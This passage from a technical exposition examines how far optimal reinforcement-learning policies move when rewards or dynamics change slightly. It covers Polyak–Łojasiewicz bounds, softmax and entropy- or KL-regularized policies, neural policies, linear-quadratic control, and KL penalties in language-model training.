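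So every old solution is within Le/m of a new one. Exchanging f₁ and f₂ shows that every new solution is within Le/m of an old one, hence the Hausdorff distance between S₁ and S₂ is at most Le/m. Chen, Li and So (2025) give this proof in *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization*, where they assume the error bound from the start.

No smaller bound holds in general. For example, subtracting ew from (m/2)w² changes the slope by e everywhere, so L = 1, and the minimizer moves from 0 to e/m.

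For a particular function, though, the bound can be very loose, because the same m must work everywhere, including where the slope is small relative to the function's height above its minimum. Karimi and colleagues use w² + 3 sin²(w) as an example of a nonconvex function that satisfies the PL inequality. They give the constant as 1/32, but any m up to about 0.175 works. The gentle slope near w = 2.2 sets this limit, while the curvature at the minimum, w = 0, is 8. A small tilt of size e therefore moves the minimizer by about e/8, whereas the bound with m = 0.175 allows 5.7e.

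The proof uses the inequality for f₁ to show that every new solution is close to an old one, and the inequality for f₂ to show that every old solution is close to a new one. If only the original problem satisfies the inequality, then, as with upper hemicontinuity, no solution can appear far from S₁, but solutions in S₁ can disappear.

The bound also applies to the set of solutions, while an algorithm returns only one of them. Suppose the objective over (w₁, w₂) changes from w₁² to (w₁ − 0.001)². The line of solutions shifts by 0.001, but training may end at (0, 0) before the change and at (0.001, 50) after it.

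Starting the second run from the first run's solution avoids this. At that point the gradient of f₂ has norm at most Le, so by the PL inequality f₂ is at most (Le)²/(2m) above its minimum. The bound on path length then implies that gradient flow on f₂ ends at a solution within Le/m of the old one. A run started from random weights has no such guarantee.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, treat how far the solution set moves separately from which solution is chosen. They assume a PL inequality only near the solutions, again with one constant for all the problems, and add conditions on how the objective behaves far from them. These assumptions allow bounded solution sets with many members, such as closed loops, and the sets still move at most in proportion to the perturbation. But finding the member that is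 best or worst by some other criterion remains hard. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed for accuracy ε grows like (1/ε)ᵏ, where k is the dimension of the set.

All these distances are between parameters. They carry over to action probabilities if the probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in w.

### What quadratic growth gives by itself

The L/m bound requires a limit on how much the gradient changes. It is often easier to limit how much the values change, as the value bounds for rewards and dynamics do.

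Suppose f₁ and f₂ differ by at most δ at every w, and f₁ has quadratic growth with constant m. Let v be any minimizer of f₂, let w be the closest minimizer of f₁, and let d be the distance between them. Then

(m/2)d² ≤ f₁(v) − f₁(w) ≤ f₂(v) − f₂(w) + 2δ ≤ 2δ.

The first step is quadratic growth, the second replaces f₁ with f₂ at a cost of δ each time, and the third holds because v minimizes f₂. It follows that

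d ≤ 2√(δ/m).

In an MDP with γ = 0.9, changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes the value of each policy by at most 0.01. With m = 1, the optimal parameters then move by at most 0.2. If the reward change is a hundred times smaller, the bound shrinks only tenfold, to 0.02.

The distance the minimizer moves sometimes does scale with the square root of the perturbation's size. For example, lowering f₁(w) = w² by 0.011 in a very narrow dip around w = 0.1 puts the bottom of the dip at about −0.001. This is below the old minimum of 0, so the minimizer moves from 0 to about 0.1. A dip a hundred times shallower, placed at w = 0.01, moves the minimizer by 0.01, a tenth as far.

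These dips have steep sides. The bound improves to a proportional one if the change in the objective, h = f₂ − f₁, varies slowly with w. Suppose h differs between any two points by at most Le times the distance between them. Then

(m/2)d² ≤ f₁(v) − f₁(w) = [f₂(v) − f₂(w)] − [h(v) − h(w)] ≤ Le · d,

and so d ≤ 2Le/m. This is twice the PL bound, but the proof never uses the fact that the gradient is zero at a solution. It therefore still works when w has to stay in a fixed region and the optimum is on the boundary, as with a probability that is best at 0 or 1.

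In *Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations*, Gfrerer and Klatte (2016) call the proportional case upper Lipschitz stability and the square-root case upper Hölder stability. Their conditions for each also cover changes in the constraints. Such changes can cause square-root movement even without any dips. For example, the largest w that satisfies w² ≤ θ is √θ.

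If the objective is flatter than quadratic at its minimum, neither bound applies. In the steering example, the loss (a² − θ)² becomes a⁴ at θ = 0, which is smaller than any fixed positive multiple of a² when a is close enough to 0. As θ increases from 0, the slope of the loss changes only in proportion to θ, but the best action moves by √θ.

### Why the constant must be uniform

In the two-room problem, let p be the probability of choosing room B. The value at the start is 9 + 9xp, so at distance d from the best p, the loss is 9|x|d. Since d is at most 1, the loss is at least 9|x|d², so quadratic growth holds with m = 18|x|.

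Changing x by e changes the slope of the loss by 9e, so L = 9 and the proportional bound is

2Le/m = 18e/(18|x|) = e/|x|.

With x = 0.01, the bound is below 1 for every e below 0.01. The solution set in this problem is always {0}, {1} or the whole interval from 0 to 1, and only {1} has every point less than 1 away from the old optimum p = 1. So the policy can't change, which matches the tolerance of 0.01 found earlier for the reward inside room B. But as x approaches 0, m goes to 0 and the bound grows without limit.

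At x = 0 the loss is zero for every p, so quadratic growth holds with any constant. Each x therefore has a positive constant, but no single positive constant works for all x near 0, so the bound doesn't rule out the jump at the tie.

Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, use almost the same example, which dates from 1987: choose y between 0 and 1 to minimize x · y. They also prove that, when solution sets are closed and bounded, the solution set varies continuously with x in Hausdorff distance if and only if the minimum of every continuous second quantity over that set also varies continuously with x. If the second quantity in the two-room problem is noise, the quietest optimal policy makes no noise for x ≤ 0, because room A is an optimal choice, but makes the full noise of room B as soon as x is positive.

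Uniformity can fail even without constraints like the limits on p. For s between 0 and 1, the function w₁² + s · w₂² satisfies the PL inequality with m = 2s, and its only minimizer is the origin. This constant shrinks to 0 as s does. At s = 0, however, the function no longer depends on w₂, so the constant is 2 and every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a minimizer. A large PL constant for the original problem is therefore not evidence that one constant works for all the perturbed problems. Karimi and colleagues mention a related criticism of the PL inequality, that the constant can be arbitrarily close to zero in least-squares problems, which always satisfy it.

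A uniform PL constant is a strong assumption when the perturbation adds a small amount of a second objective, such as a penalty for long answers. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under PŁ Conditions*, consider objectives f + σh. They assume that the PL inequality holds with the same constant for all σ from 0 up to some limit. Under this assumption and some smoothness conditions, the solution set moves by at most a fixed multiple of σ.

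But these assumptions force h to have the same value at every minimizer of f. Let v minimize f + σh for some σ > 0, and let u be any minimizer of f. Since f(v) is at least f(u), h(v) can be at most h(u), or else u would give a smaller sum than v. Let w be another minimizer of f. By the bound on movement, some such v lies within a fixed multiple of σ of w. As σ goes to 0, v approaches w, so h(w) is at most h(u). Exchanging u and w gives the opposite inequality, so h(w) = h(u).

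If some of the tied solutions are better than others under the second objective, no uniform constant exists. The L/m bound can therefore apply when ties persist, such as those due to redundant weights, but not when a bonus, however small, breaks a tie.

In some cases the perturbed objective doesn't satisfy the PL inequality with any constant. Karimi and colleagues warn that the sum of two functions that satisfy it need not do so. For example, let

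f = (w₂ − w₁²)² and h = (w₂ + w₁² − 2)².

Both f and h satisfy the inequality with m = 2, and the minimizers of f form a parabola. For every σ > 0, f + σh has only two minimizers, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where its value is zero. It also has a stationary point at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2σ/(1 + σ), where its value is 4σ/(1 + σ). Gradient descent that starts with w₁ = 0 keeps w₁ at 0 and converges to this point instead of a minimizer. Adding even a tiny multiple of h therefore shrinks the set of minimizers from a parabola to two points and creates a suboptimal stationary point, while f has none.

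## Which reinforcement-learning problems satisfy such inequalities?

Most reinforcement-learning objectives do not satisfy the PL inequality for all parameter values, mainly because bounded rewards make the return bounded, rather than because of ties. Gaur and colleagues prove that a bounded, twice continuously differentiable function of unrestricted parameters can satisfy the inequality everywhere only if it is constant. This is because, if we follow the gradient uphill from a point where the loss f is above its minimum, the loss rises at the rate ‖∇f‖², which the PL inequality makes at least 2m times the current height above the minimum. The height therefore grows exponentially and eventually exceeds any bound.

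This rules out a single constant for every finite MDP whose parameters can be any real numbers, unless all policies are equally good. The inequality can still hold on a limited region, or with a constant that depends on the parameters. It can also hold everywhere if costs have no upper limit, as in linear-quadratic control.

### Softmax policies

A softmax policy stores a score θ(s, a) for each action in each state and converts the scores into probabilities:

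π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Every action has a positive probability. If one action is strictly best, the optimal policy gives the others a probability of zero, which would take an infinite difference in scores. No finite parameters are then optimal, so there is no solution set whose movement the L/m bound could limit.

In the two-room problem, let w be the score of B minus the score of A, so that the probability of choosing B is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). For x > 0 the loss is 9x(1 − p), and its slope in w has size 9xp(1 − p). Half the squared slope, divided by the loss, is

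(9x/2) · p²(1 − p).

The PL inequality requires this ratio to stay above some positive constant, but the ratio goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Near p = 0, the loss is large, but changing w hardly changes how often the agent chooses B. Near p = 1, the slope shrinks in proportion to the loss, but the inequality requires it to shrink no faster than the square root of the loss.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a weaker inequality. For a single state with a unique best action a*, it is

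‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ π(a*) · (f(θ) − f*).

With several states, the factor π(a*) becomes the smallest probability that the policy gives an optimal action in any state, divided by terms for the number of states and for how differently the current and optimal policies visit them. No constant can replace this factor. In an example from Mei and colleagues with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, a policy with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.998, but the gradient norm is only 0.0024.

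Under a PL inequality, gradient descent would multiply the loss by a fixed factor below 1 at each step. Mei and colleagues prove that for softmax policies the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, and that it can't fall faster when each state has a single best action.

The weak gradient also makes training sensitive to the starting policy. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions is close to the optimum after 100 steps. Another run, starting with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it. The rewards are the same and the starting policies are only 0.04 apart in total variation, but stopping both runs after 1,000 steps would give very different policies.

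Stopping early also smooths the jump at a tie. In the two-room problem, training with a step size of 1 takes about 1,500 gradient steps to raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.9 when x = 0.001, and about 1.5 million when x = 0.000001. After any fixed number of steps, the policy is a continuous function of x, but it changes more steeply near x = 0 the longer training lasts.

### Adding entropy

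Entropy regularization adds a temperature τ times the entropy −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) to the reward in each state. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. With a single state and rewards r(a), the best policy is the softmax policy with scores r(a)/τ, so every action keeps a positive probability and the optimal scores are finite.

Mei and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP whose starting distribution includes every state, the regularized loss satisfies

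½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ m(θ) · (f(θ) − f*), with m(θ) = τ · μ · π_min(θ)² / (S · M(θ)).

Here μ is the smallest probability of starting in any state, S is the number of states, and π_min(θ) is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action in any state. M(θ) is the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal regularized policy's discounted visit frequency to the current policy's.

This has the form of a PL inequality, except that the factor m(θ) goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic in any state, because π_min(θ) does. No proof could replace m(θ) with a positive constant, since the regularized return is still bounded. In the two-room problem with x = 0 and τ = 1, the optimum is w = 0, where A and B are equally likely. Near it, half the squared slope is about 0.25 times the loss. At w = 10, where the agent chooses B with probability 0.99995, half the squared slope is only 0.00000015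 times the loss, even though the loss is close to its maximum.

Gradient ascent converges even though the constant m(θ) varies. Mei and colleagues show that no action's probability falls below some positive number during gradient ascent, where that number depends on the problem and the starting point. Along any one run, m(θ) therefore also stays above a positive number, and the loss falls exponentially. Jongeneel, Kuhn and Li (2023), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Policy Gradient Algorithms*, treat noisy gradients, for which the lower bound holds only with high probability. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends exponential convergence to policies that compute their scores from features instead of storing them in a table.

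Stability requires one constant that holds for all the perturbed problems. Fixing the temperature and excluding policies with very small action probabilities provides one, but the resulting L/m bound can be extremely loose. In the two-room problem with x = 0.01 and τ = 0.01, the optimal score difference w is 9x/τ = 9, and it moves by 900 times any change in x. L and m must hold for all w from 0 to 9. L is at least 2.25, because at w = 0 the slope of the loss changes by 2.25 times any change in x, and m is at most 0.0000012, the curvature of the loss at the optimum. The bound is therefore at least 1.8 million times the change in x.

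The bound is so loose partly because it measures change in the scores. When a policy is nearly deterministic, even a large change in the scores barely changes the probabilities, so it is better to bound the change in the policy directly.

Softmax scores are also never unique, even when the optimal policy is, because adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. With ten states, the optimal scores form a flat ten-dimensional set that represents a single policy. This does no harm because gradient steps never change the sum of the scores in a state. The starting scores therefore determine which point in the set a run approaches.

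### Other maps from scores to probabilities

A formula other than softmax might give a better constant. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that maximize the average score minus a measure of divergence from a reference policy, and uses the same divergence to regularize the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives softmax. Tsallis divergences, a family with a parameter α between 0 and 1, give probabilities that fall off like a power of the score instead of exponentially.

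The PL constant again depends on the policy and is zero at deterministic ones. To get a uniform constant, Labbi and colleagues raise any probability below a threshold and subtract the added probability from the action that the policy favors most relative to the reference. They prove that this never lowers the regularized value. Nearly deterministic policies can therefore be excluded from training without losing the optimum, and one PL constant holds for all the remaining policies.

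That constant can be tiny. For softmax it contains a factor of at most

exp(−32/(τ(1 − γ)²μ)).

With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ten equally likely starting states, this factor is e^(−320,000). For the Tsallis divergence with α = 0.5, it is about 10⁻³⁰. This improves the convergence theory by making the guaranteed training time polynomial instead of exponential, but both factors are too small to give a useful bound on how far solutions move.

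Labbi and colleagues also tested a Tsallis version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, with 25 random seeds per setting. It achieved higher returns than ordinary PPO on a pole-balancing task with noisy rewards and on an exploration task with a single rewarding path. They measured returns and learning speed, but not how much the policies changed when the reward changed.

### Neural policies

Neural networks add another difficulty, because the map from parameters to policies can itself create suboptimal stationary points. The example that Gaur and colleagues construct, with smooth policies and exactly representable values, has one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and a single parameter θ. The probability of the better action is

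p = ½ + ¼ sin θ, for θ from −π to π.

Both probabilities lie between ¼ and ¾. The best available policy has p = ¾, at θ = π/2. The slope is also zero at θ = −π/2, but there p is ¼, the worst available value. The PL inequality therefore fails for every positive constant.

This stationary point is not a trap. The loss has a peak there, so the slightest push sends gradient descent away from it. A second example does contain a trap:

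p = ½ + (cos θ + ½ cos 2θ)/6.

Here the first action has reward u ≥ 0, the second has reward 0, and a KL penalty with coefficient τ > 0 pulls the policy toward choosing both equally often. At θ = π, the probability p of the first action is 5/12. Raising p to ½ would reduce the penalty without lowering the reward, but moving θ in either direction first lowers p to 3/8. Gradient descent that starts near θ = π therefore converges to it, although the loss there is at least u/12 + 0.0139τ above the minimum. A stronger penalty increases this lower bound. The penalty is convex in the action probabilities, but the loss has this local minimum because of how θ determines them.

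Neither example is a neural network, but Gaur and colleagues find a similar obstruction in neural networks. It arises in a network with at least two hidden layers, fixed output weights and an activation function, such as tanh, that maps 0 to 0. If all the hidden weights are zero, changing the weights of any one hidden layer doesn't affect the output, because the other hidden layers still output 0. The gradient is then zero and the policy equals the reference policy. If the reference policy isn't optimal, no PL inequality holds on any region containing this point.

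The smallest version has two weights and two actions, labeled a = 1 and a = −1, with the score

tanh(w₂ · tanh(w₁a)).

At w₁ = w₂ = 0, changing either weight alone does not change the policy, but raising both favors action 1. Reversing the signs of both weights also leaves the policy unchanged. If action 1 has the higher reward and the KL penalty is strong enough for some finite weights to be optimal, the optimal weights form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. These curves are enough to rule out the PL inequality on the whole plane, because a smooth function that satisfies it there has a connected solution set.

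Gaur and colleagues derive curvature near the starting parameters instead of assuming a PL inequality. The network starts at the reference policy, and they require moving the parameters in any direction to change the policy at a nonzero rate. Formally, they compute the covariance across actions of the scores' gradients with respect to the parameters, average it over starting states, and require the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be at least some λ > 0.

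The KL penalty then curves upward in every direction, by at least τ(1 − γ)λ/2 in some ball around the starting parameters. The reward term may curve downward, but only by a limited amount, so a large enough τ outweighs it. The total curvature in the ball is then at least

m = τ(1 − γ)λ/4

for every reward in the family considered. The loss has exactly one minimizer in the ball, and it moves by at most L/m times the change in the reward's parameters. Gaur and colleagues thus prove, for a class of neural policies, the uniform curvature that a stability bound needs.

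The minimizer is the best policy in the ball, but there may be better ones outside it. A large τ also keeps the policy close to the reference whatever the reward is. In the numerical example, with τ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the regularized policy chooses the better action with probability at most about 62%, whereas the unregularized optimum always chooses it.

The eigenvalue condition also excludes redundant parameters, because a direction that doesn't change the policy gives an eigenvalue of zero. If the network only distinguishes two groups of states and there are two actions, it can have at most two trainable parameters and still satisfy the condition. Ordinary networks have far more. Gaur and colleagues use wide layers but control all the layers' weights with a small, fixed number of trainable parameters.

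### Continuous actions

With finitely many actions, the value in a state is linear in the action probabilities, so it has no curvature to prevent the optimal policy from jumping when a small change in rewards or dynamics breaks a tie between actions. With a continuous action, such as a steering angle or a motor force, the value can be curved in the action itself.

If Q*(s, a) is strongly concave in a with constant m at some state s, then that state has exactly one best action. By the quadratic-growth bound, the best action moves by at most 2√(δ/m) when Q* changes by at most δ. This bound needs no uniform constant because only the original Q* has to be strongly concave.

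Q* includes the value of the next state, so the dynamics must preserve concavity. This holds if the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, the reward is jointly concave in the state and action, and the set of allowed state–action pairs is convex. Each Bellman update then turns a concave value function into another concave one. If the reward also contains a strongly concave term in the action, such as −a², Q* is strongly concave in the action.

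*Conditions for the uniqueness of optimal policies of discounted Markov decision processes* (Cruz-Suárez, Montes-de-Oca and Salem-Silva, 2004) gives three sets of conditions that guarantee a unique optimal policy. Two rely mainly on convexity, and the third uses an ordering of the transition distributions and a cost with a single minimizing action. Uniqueness alone doesn't limit how fast the best action moves, as the steering example showed when its obstacle was just appearing.

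Two separate peaks bring back the jump. In the steering example, fix the obstacle's size at θ = 1 and add a slight preference x for the right, so that the reward becomes

−(a² − 1)² + xa,

where a now runs from −2 to 2. The curvature at each peak is 8, so a small change in x moves each peak by only about x/8. But as x rises through zero, the best action jumps from about −1 to about 1.

The difference in height between the peaks now plays the role of the action gap. If every action outside the neighborhood of the highest peak is worse than the peak by at least h, a change in Q* smaller than h/2 cannot move the best action out of that neighborhood. The curvature of Q* limits how far the best action can move within the neighborhood.

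A learning algorithm that makes small improvements can fail to follow the optimal policy when it jumps. Suppose the car already swerves left and x rises slowly from below zero. The optimal policy jumps to the right at x = 0, where the two sides are equally good, but gradient ascent keeps the action at the left peak until that peak disappears at x ≈ 1.54. Just before the car switches to the right, it earns 3 less reward than it could.

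### Linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. Engineers use it to stabilize aircraft, motors and many other systems near a target. In one dimension the problem is

z′ = cz + bu, with a cost of qz² + ru² at each step,

where z is the state and u is the control. The aim is to minimize the total cost. The best policy has the form u = −kz, where the number k is the gain, so choosing a policy means choosing k. (A discount factor γ has the same effect as multiplying c and b by √γ.)

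Under this policy the state is multiplied by c − bk at each step. Starting from z = 1, the total cost is

J(k) = (q + rk²)/(1 − (c − bk)²)

if c − bk lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the state doesn't die out, and the cost is infinite except in special cases. The lowest cost P satisfies the Riccati equation, which is the Bellman equation for this problem, and it determines the best gain k*:

P = q + c²rP/(r + b²P), k* = bcP/(r + b²P).

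When all four coefficients are 1, the first equation becomes P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and k* = 0.618. Raising the state coefficient c in the dynamics by 1%, to 1.01, raises P to 1.633 and k* to 0.626, which is an increase of about 1.3% in the optimal gain.

The best gain is unique if q and r are positive and b isn't zero. The Riccati equation then has exactly one positive solution, and rearranging the cost gives

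J(k) − P = (r + b²P)(k − k*)²/(1 − (c − bk)²),

which is positive for every stabilizing gain other than k*. In several dimensions, the standard conditions are that every direction of control is costly, the controls can stabilize every part of the system that wouldn't settle on its own, and the state cost detects every such part.

With all coefficients equal to 1, the cost J(k) satisfies the PL inequality with m ≈ 4.98 for every stabilizing gain. The argument against bounded objectives doesn't apply, because J(k) goes to infinity at both ends of the stabilizing range, k = 0 and k = 2. For c = 1.01, m is about 5.00. The slope of the new cost at the old optimal gain, 0.618, is −0.052, so by the error bound the new optimum is at most 0.052/5.00 = 0.0104 from the old one. The actual distance is 0.0083, so the bound is about a quarter too large, whereas for softmax scores the PL bound can be thousands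 of times too large.

The optimal gain becomes very sensitive when the best controller barely stabilizes the system. With c = b = r = 1, lowering the state cost q has this effect:

| State cost q | Best gain | Factor multiplying the state each step | Change in gain per unit change in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 50 |

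For small q the gain is close to √q, so its rate of change grows without limit as q approaches zero. The curvature of J at the optimum also grows, but the sensitivity of its slope to q grows faster. A large m therefore does not guarantee a small L/m.

The best gain can even jump when the control coefficient b changes sign. With c = q = r = 1, it tends to 1 as b falls to zero and to −1 as b rises to zero. At b = 0 the control does nothing, and no gain has a finite cost. Discounting removes both this jump and the unlimited sensitivity to q, because the state's contribution to the cost then shrinks even without control. The lack of discounting also made long-run average rewards fragile.

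Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, explains that discrete-time problems, like the one above, satisfy the PL inequality for all stabilizing gains, while continuous-time problems generally don't. His example is a system whose control sets its velocity, with the cost

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k) for k > 0.

The best gain is k = 1. As k grows, the cost increases without limit but the slope never exceeds ½. Half the squared slope, divided by the excess cost, therefore falls toward zero, from about 1 near the best gain to 0.03 at k = 10 and 0.0026 at k = 100, so no single PL constant works for every k.

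Two weaker properties hold for continuous-time problems. A "semiglobal" PL inequality has a positive constant on every closed and bounded set of stabilizing gains, but the constant may shrink as the set grows. A "saturated" inequality holds for all stabilizing gains with fixed positive numbers α and β:

‖∇J‖ ≥ √(α · r/(β + r)), where r is now the excess cost J(k) − P.

Near the optimum, this inequality behaves like the PL inequality, but far from it, it guarantees only a slope close to √α. If a perturbation changes the slope at the old optimum by less than √α, the inequality bounds the old gain's excess cost in the new problem, but it gives no bound for larger changes.

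Sontag also approximates his continuous-time example with steps of length h. At h = 1, the approximation is the problem above with all coefficients equal to 1. The PL constant is positive for every h but shrinks to zero as h does. The best gain, (√(h² + 4) − h)/2, still changes smoothly, from 0.618 at h = 1 to 0.951 at h = 0.1 and toward 1 as h goes to zero. A uniform PL constant is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. The constant shrinks to zero because of very large gains, which do not affect how the optimum moves.

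Similar inequalities hold for some problems where the dynamics are uncertain. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) optimizes a single controller for the average cost over several linear systems. It proves quadratic growth and a PL-type inequality for controllers in a certain set, provided the systems don't differ too much.

Other changes to the problem leave only local guarantees. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control*, study a one-dimensional system in which random noise multiplies the control, and they minimize the state's long-run growth rate instead of a quadratic cost. They smooth the objective because the usual gradient formula fails at the optimum. They prove that a PL inequality holds near a local optimum, with a constant that does not shrink as the smoothing is removed.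 Their numerical tests suggest that this optimum is the only one, but they don't prove it, so a small change in the noise distribution could in principle make a very different control gain optimal.

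## How much stability does entropy or KL regularization buy, and at what cost?

Entropy regularization makes the optimal policy change gradually, rather than jump, as rewards pass through a tie. A higher temperature τ makes the change more gradual but loses more reward, and in the two-room problem no rule for choosing a room can change as gradually while losing much less. When people train language models, they usually weight the corresponding KL penalty so lightly that the bound on how far the policy can move is too loose to be useful.

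### Why only one optimum remains

Consider one state with n actions whose values are q(a). The agent chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximize

Σ p(a) · q(a) − τ · Σ p(a) log p(a).

Let p*(a) = exp(q(a)/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(q(b)/τ) over all actions b. Taking logarithms gives q(a) = τ log p*(a) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ · Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p*(a)).

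The last sum is the KL divergence of p from p*. It is zero if p = p* and positive for every other p, so the softmax policy p* is the only optimum, even when several actions tie.

With many states, τ log Z takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ).

Like the maximum, τ log Z never changes by more than the largest change in the values it combines. By the earlier arguments, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and changing each reward by at most e changes Q by at most e/(1 − γ). The optimal policy in each state is the softmax of Q/τ, so it is unique too. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves uniqueness for continuous states and actions as well.

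### How far the policy can move

Suppose a reward change moves the values in some state by d(a), where every d(a) lies between −D and D. Imagine the values moving from old to new in a straight line. Differentiating the softmax formula shows that each probability changes at the rate

p(a) · (d(a) − d̄)/τ,

where d̄ is the average of d(a) under the current policy. The total variation distance from the old policy grows at most at half the sum of the sizes of these rates, which is 1/(2τ) times the average distance of d(a) from its mean. That average is at most the standard deviation of d(a), which is at most D. The policy in this state therefore moves by at most D/(2τ), and since D is at most e/(1 − γ), it moves by at most

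e/(2τ(1 − γ)).

Xu proves this bound with a lemma about the softmax function. No smaller constant works in general, as the two-room problem shows at x = 0. Raising every reward on B's side by e and lowering every reward on A's side by e opens a gap of 20e. For small e, this raises the probability of B by 5e/τ, which is exactly the bound at γ = 0.9. Jhaveri and colleagues prove a similar bound for continuous actions, with a constant of about 0.61 instead of 0.5 when Q changes by less than τ/2.

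Only the start state of the two-room problem offers a choice, so it is the only state with any entropy. The probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + exp(−9x/τ)):

| x | No regularization | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| −0.001 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.498 |
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.502 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

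The policy depends only on the ratio x/τ, so lowering the temperature tenfold makes the curve ten times narrower. At τ = 0.01 the policy is continuous, but moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 still raises the probability of B from 0.29 to 0.71.

### What the stability costs

The regularized optimum scores at least as well on the regularized objective as an ordinary optimal policy does. Whatever it loses in return, it must therefore make up in entropy bonuses. The bonus at each step is between 0 and τ log n, so the loss in the original return is at most

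τ log n/(1 − γ).

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give this argument for KL penalties too. They also show that in any one finite problem, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, much faster than the bound. With x = 0.01 in the two-room problem, the loss is 0.043 at τ = 1, 0.026 at τ = 0.1 and only 0.00001 at τ = 0.01. The loss is small when the temperature is far below the action gap because the policy is almost deterministic. Over all values of x, the largest loss is 0.28τ, at a gap of about 1.3τ, where the action probabilities still change substantially with x.

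Multiplying the constant in the movement bound by the cost bound gives

log n/(2(1 − γ)²),

which does not contain τ. For two actions this product is about 35 when γ = 0.9 and about 3,500 when γ = 0.99. Tuning the temperature can only trade one guarantee against the other.

Suppose each reward may be wrong by up to 0.001, γ = 0.9, and we want the policy to move by no more than 0.1 in any state. The movement bound requires τ = 0.05, and with two actions at every step, regularization could then reduce the return by as much as 0.35. Optimizing the slightly wrong reward without regularization reduces it by at most 0.02. The guarantee therefore makes sense only if someone cares about the policy itself as well as the return, like the people who want quiet in the two-room problem.

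One might suspect that softmax is a wasteful way to smooth a policy, but in the two-room problem it is close to the best possible. Take any rule whose probability of choosing B changes by at most c times the change in x. At x = 0, this probability is either at most ½ or at least ½. If it is at most ½, then at x = 1/(4c) it is at most ¾, so the agent chooses the worse room at least a quarter of the time and loses at least

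¼ · 9/(4c) = 0.56/c.

If it is at least ½, the same thing happens at x = −1/(4c). For softmax, c is 9/(4τ) and the worst loss is 0.28τ, or 0.63/c. That is only 11% more than the minimum for any rule.

Rules with a much gentler slope have to lose much more reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which produces a policy that chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the two-room problem, this policy would barely react to small changes in x. But at x = 1, where room B's reward is twice room A's, it would still choose A a third of the time and lose 3 of a possible 18 in expected reward.

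### KL penalties in language-model training

A language model already writes well before reinforcement learning starts, and an entropy bonus would push it toward random text. Developers therefore often use KL regularization instead. They subtract β times the KL divergence of the policy from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If we treat a whole response y as one action, the derivation above gives the unique optimum

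π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)/Z.

Training software often applies the penalty to each token separately, but *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that without discounting, this is equivalent to penalizing the whole response. The optimal policy then moves by at most e/(2β) when the rewards change by at most e.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the odds between two responses. Responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference, whatever β is. If one response has a higher reward, its odds grow by a factor of exp(difference/β), which can be enormous for the coefficients in use:

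| Coefficient β | Factor for a reward advantage of 0.1 | Reward change at which the movement bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | 0.0002 |
| 0 | unlimited | no bound |

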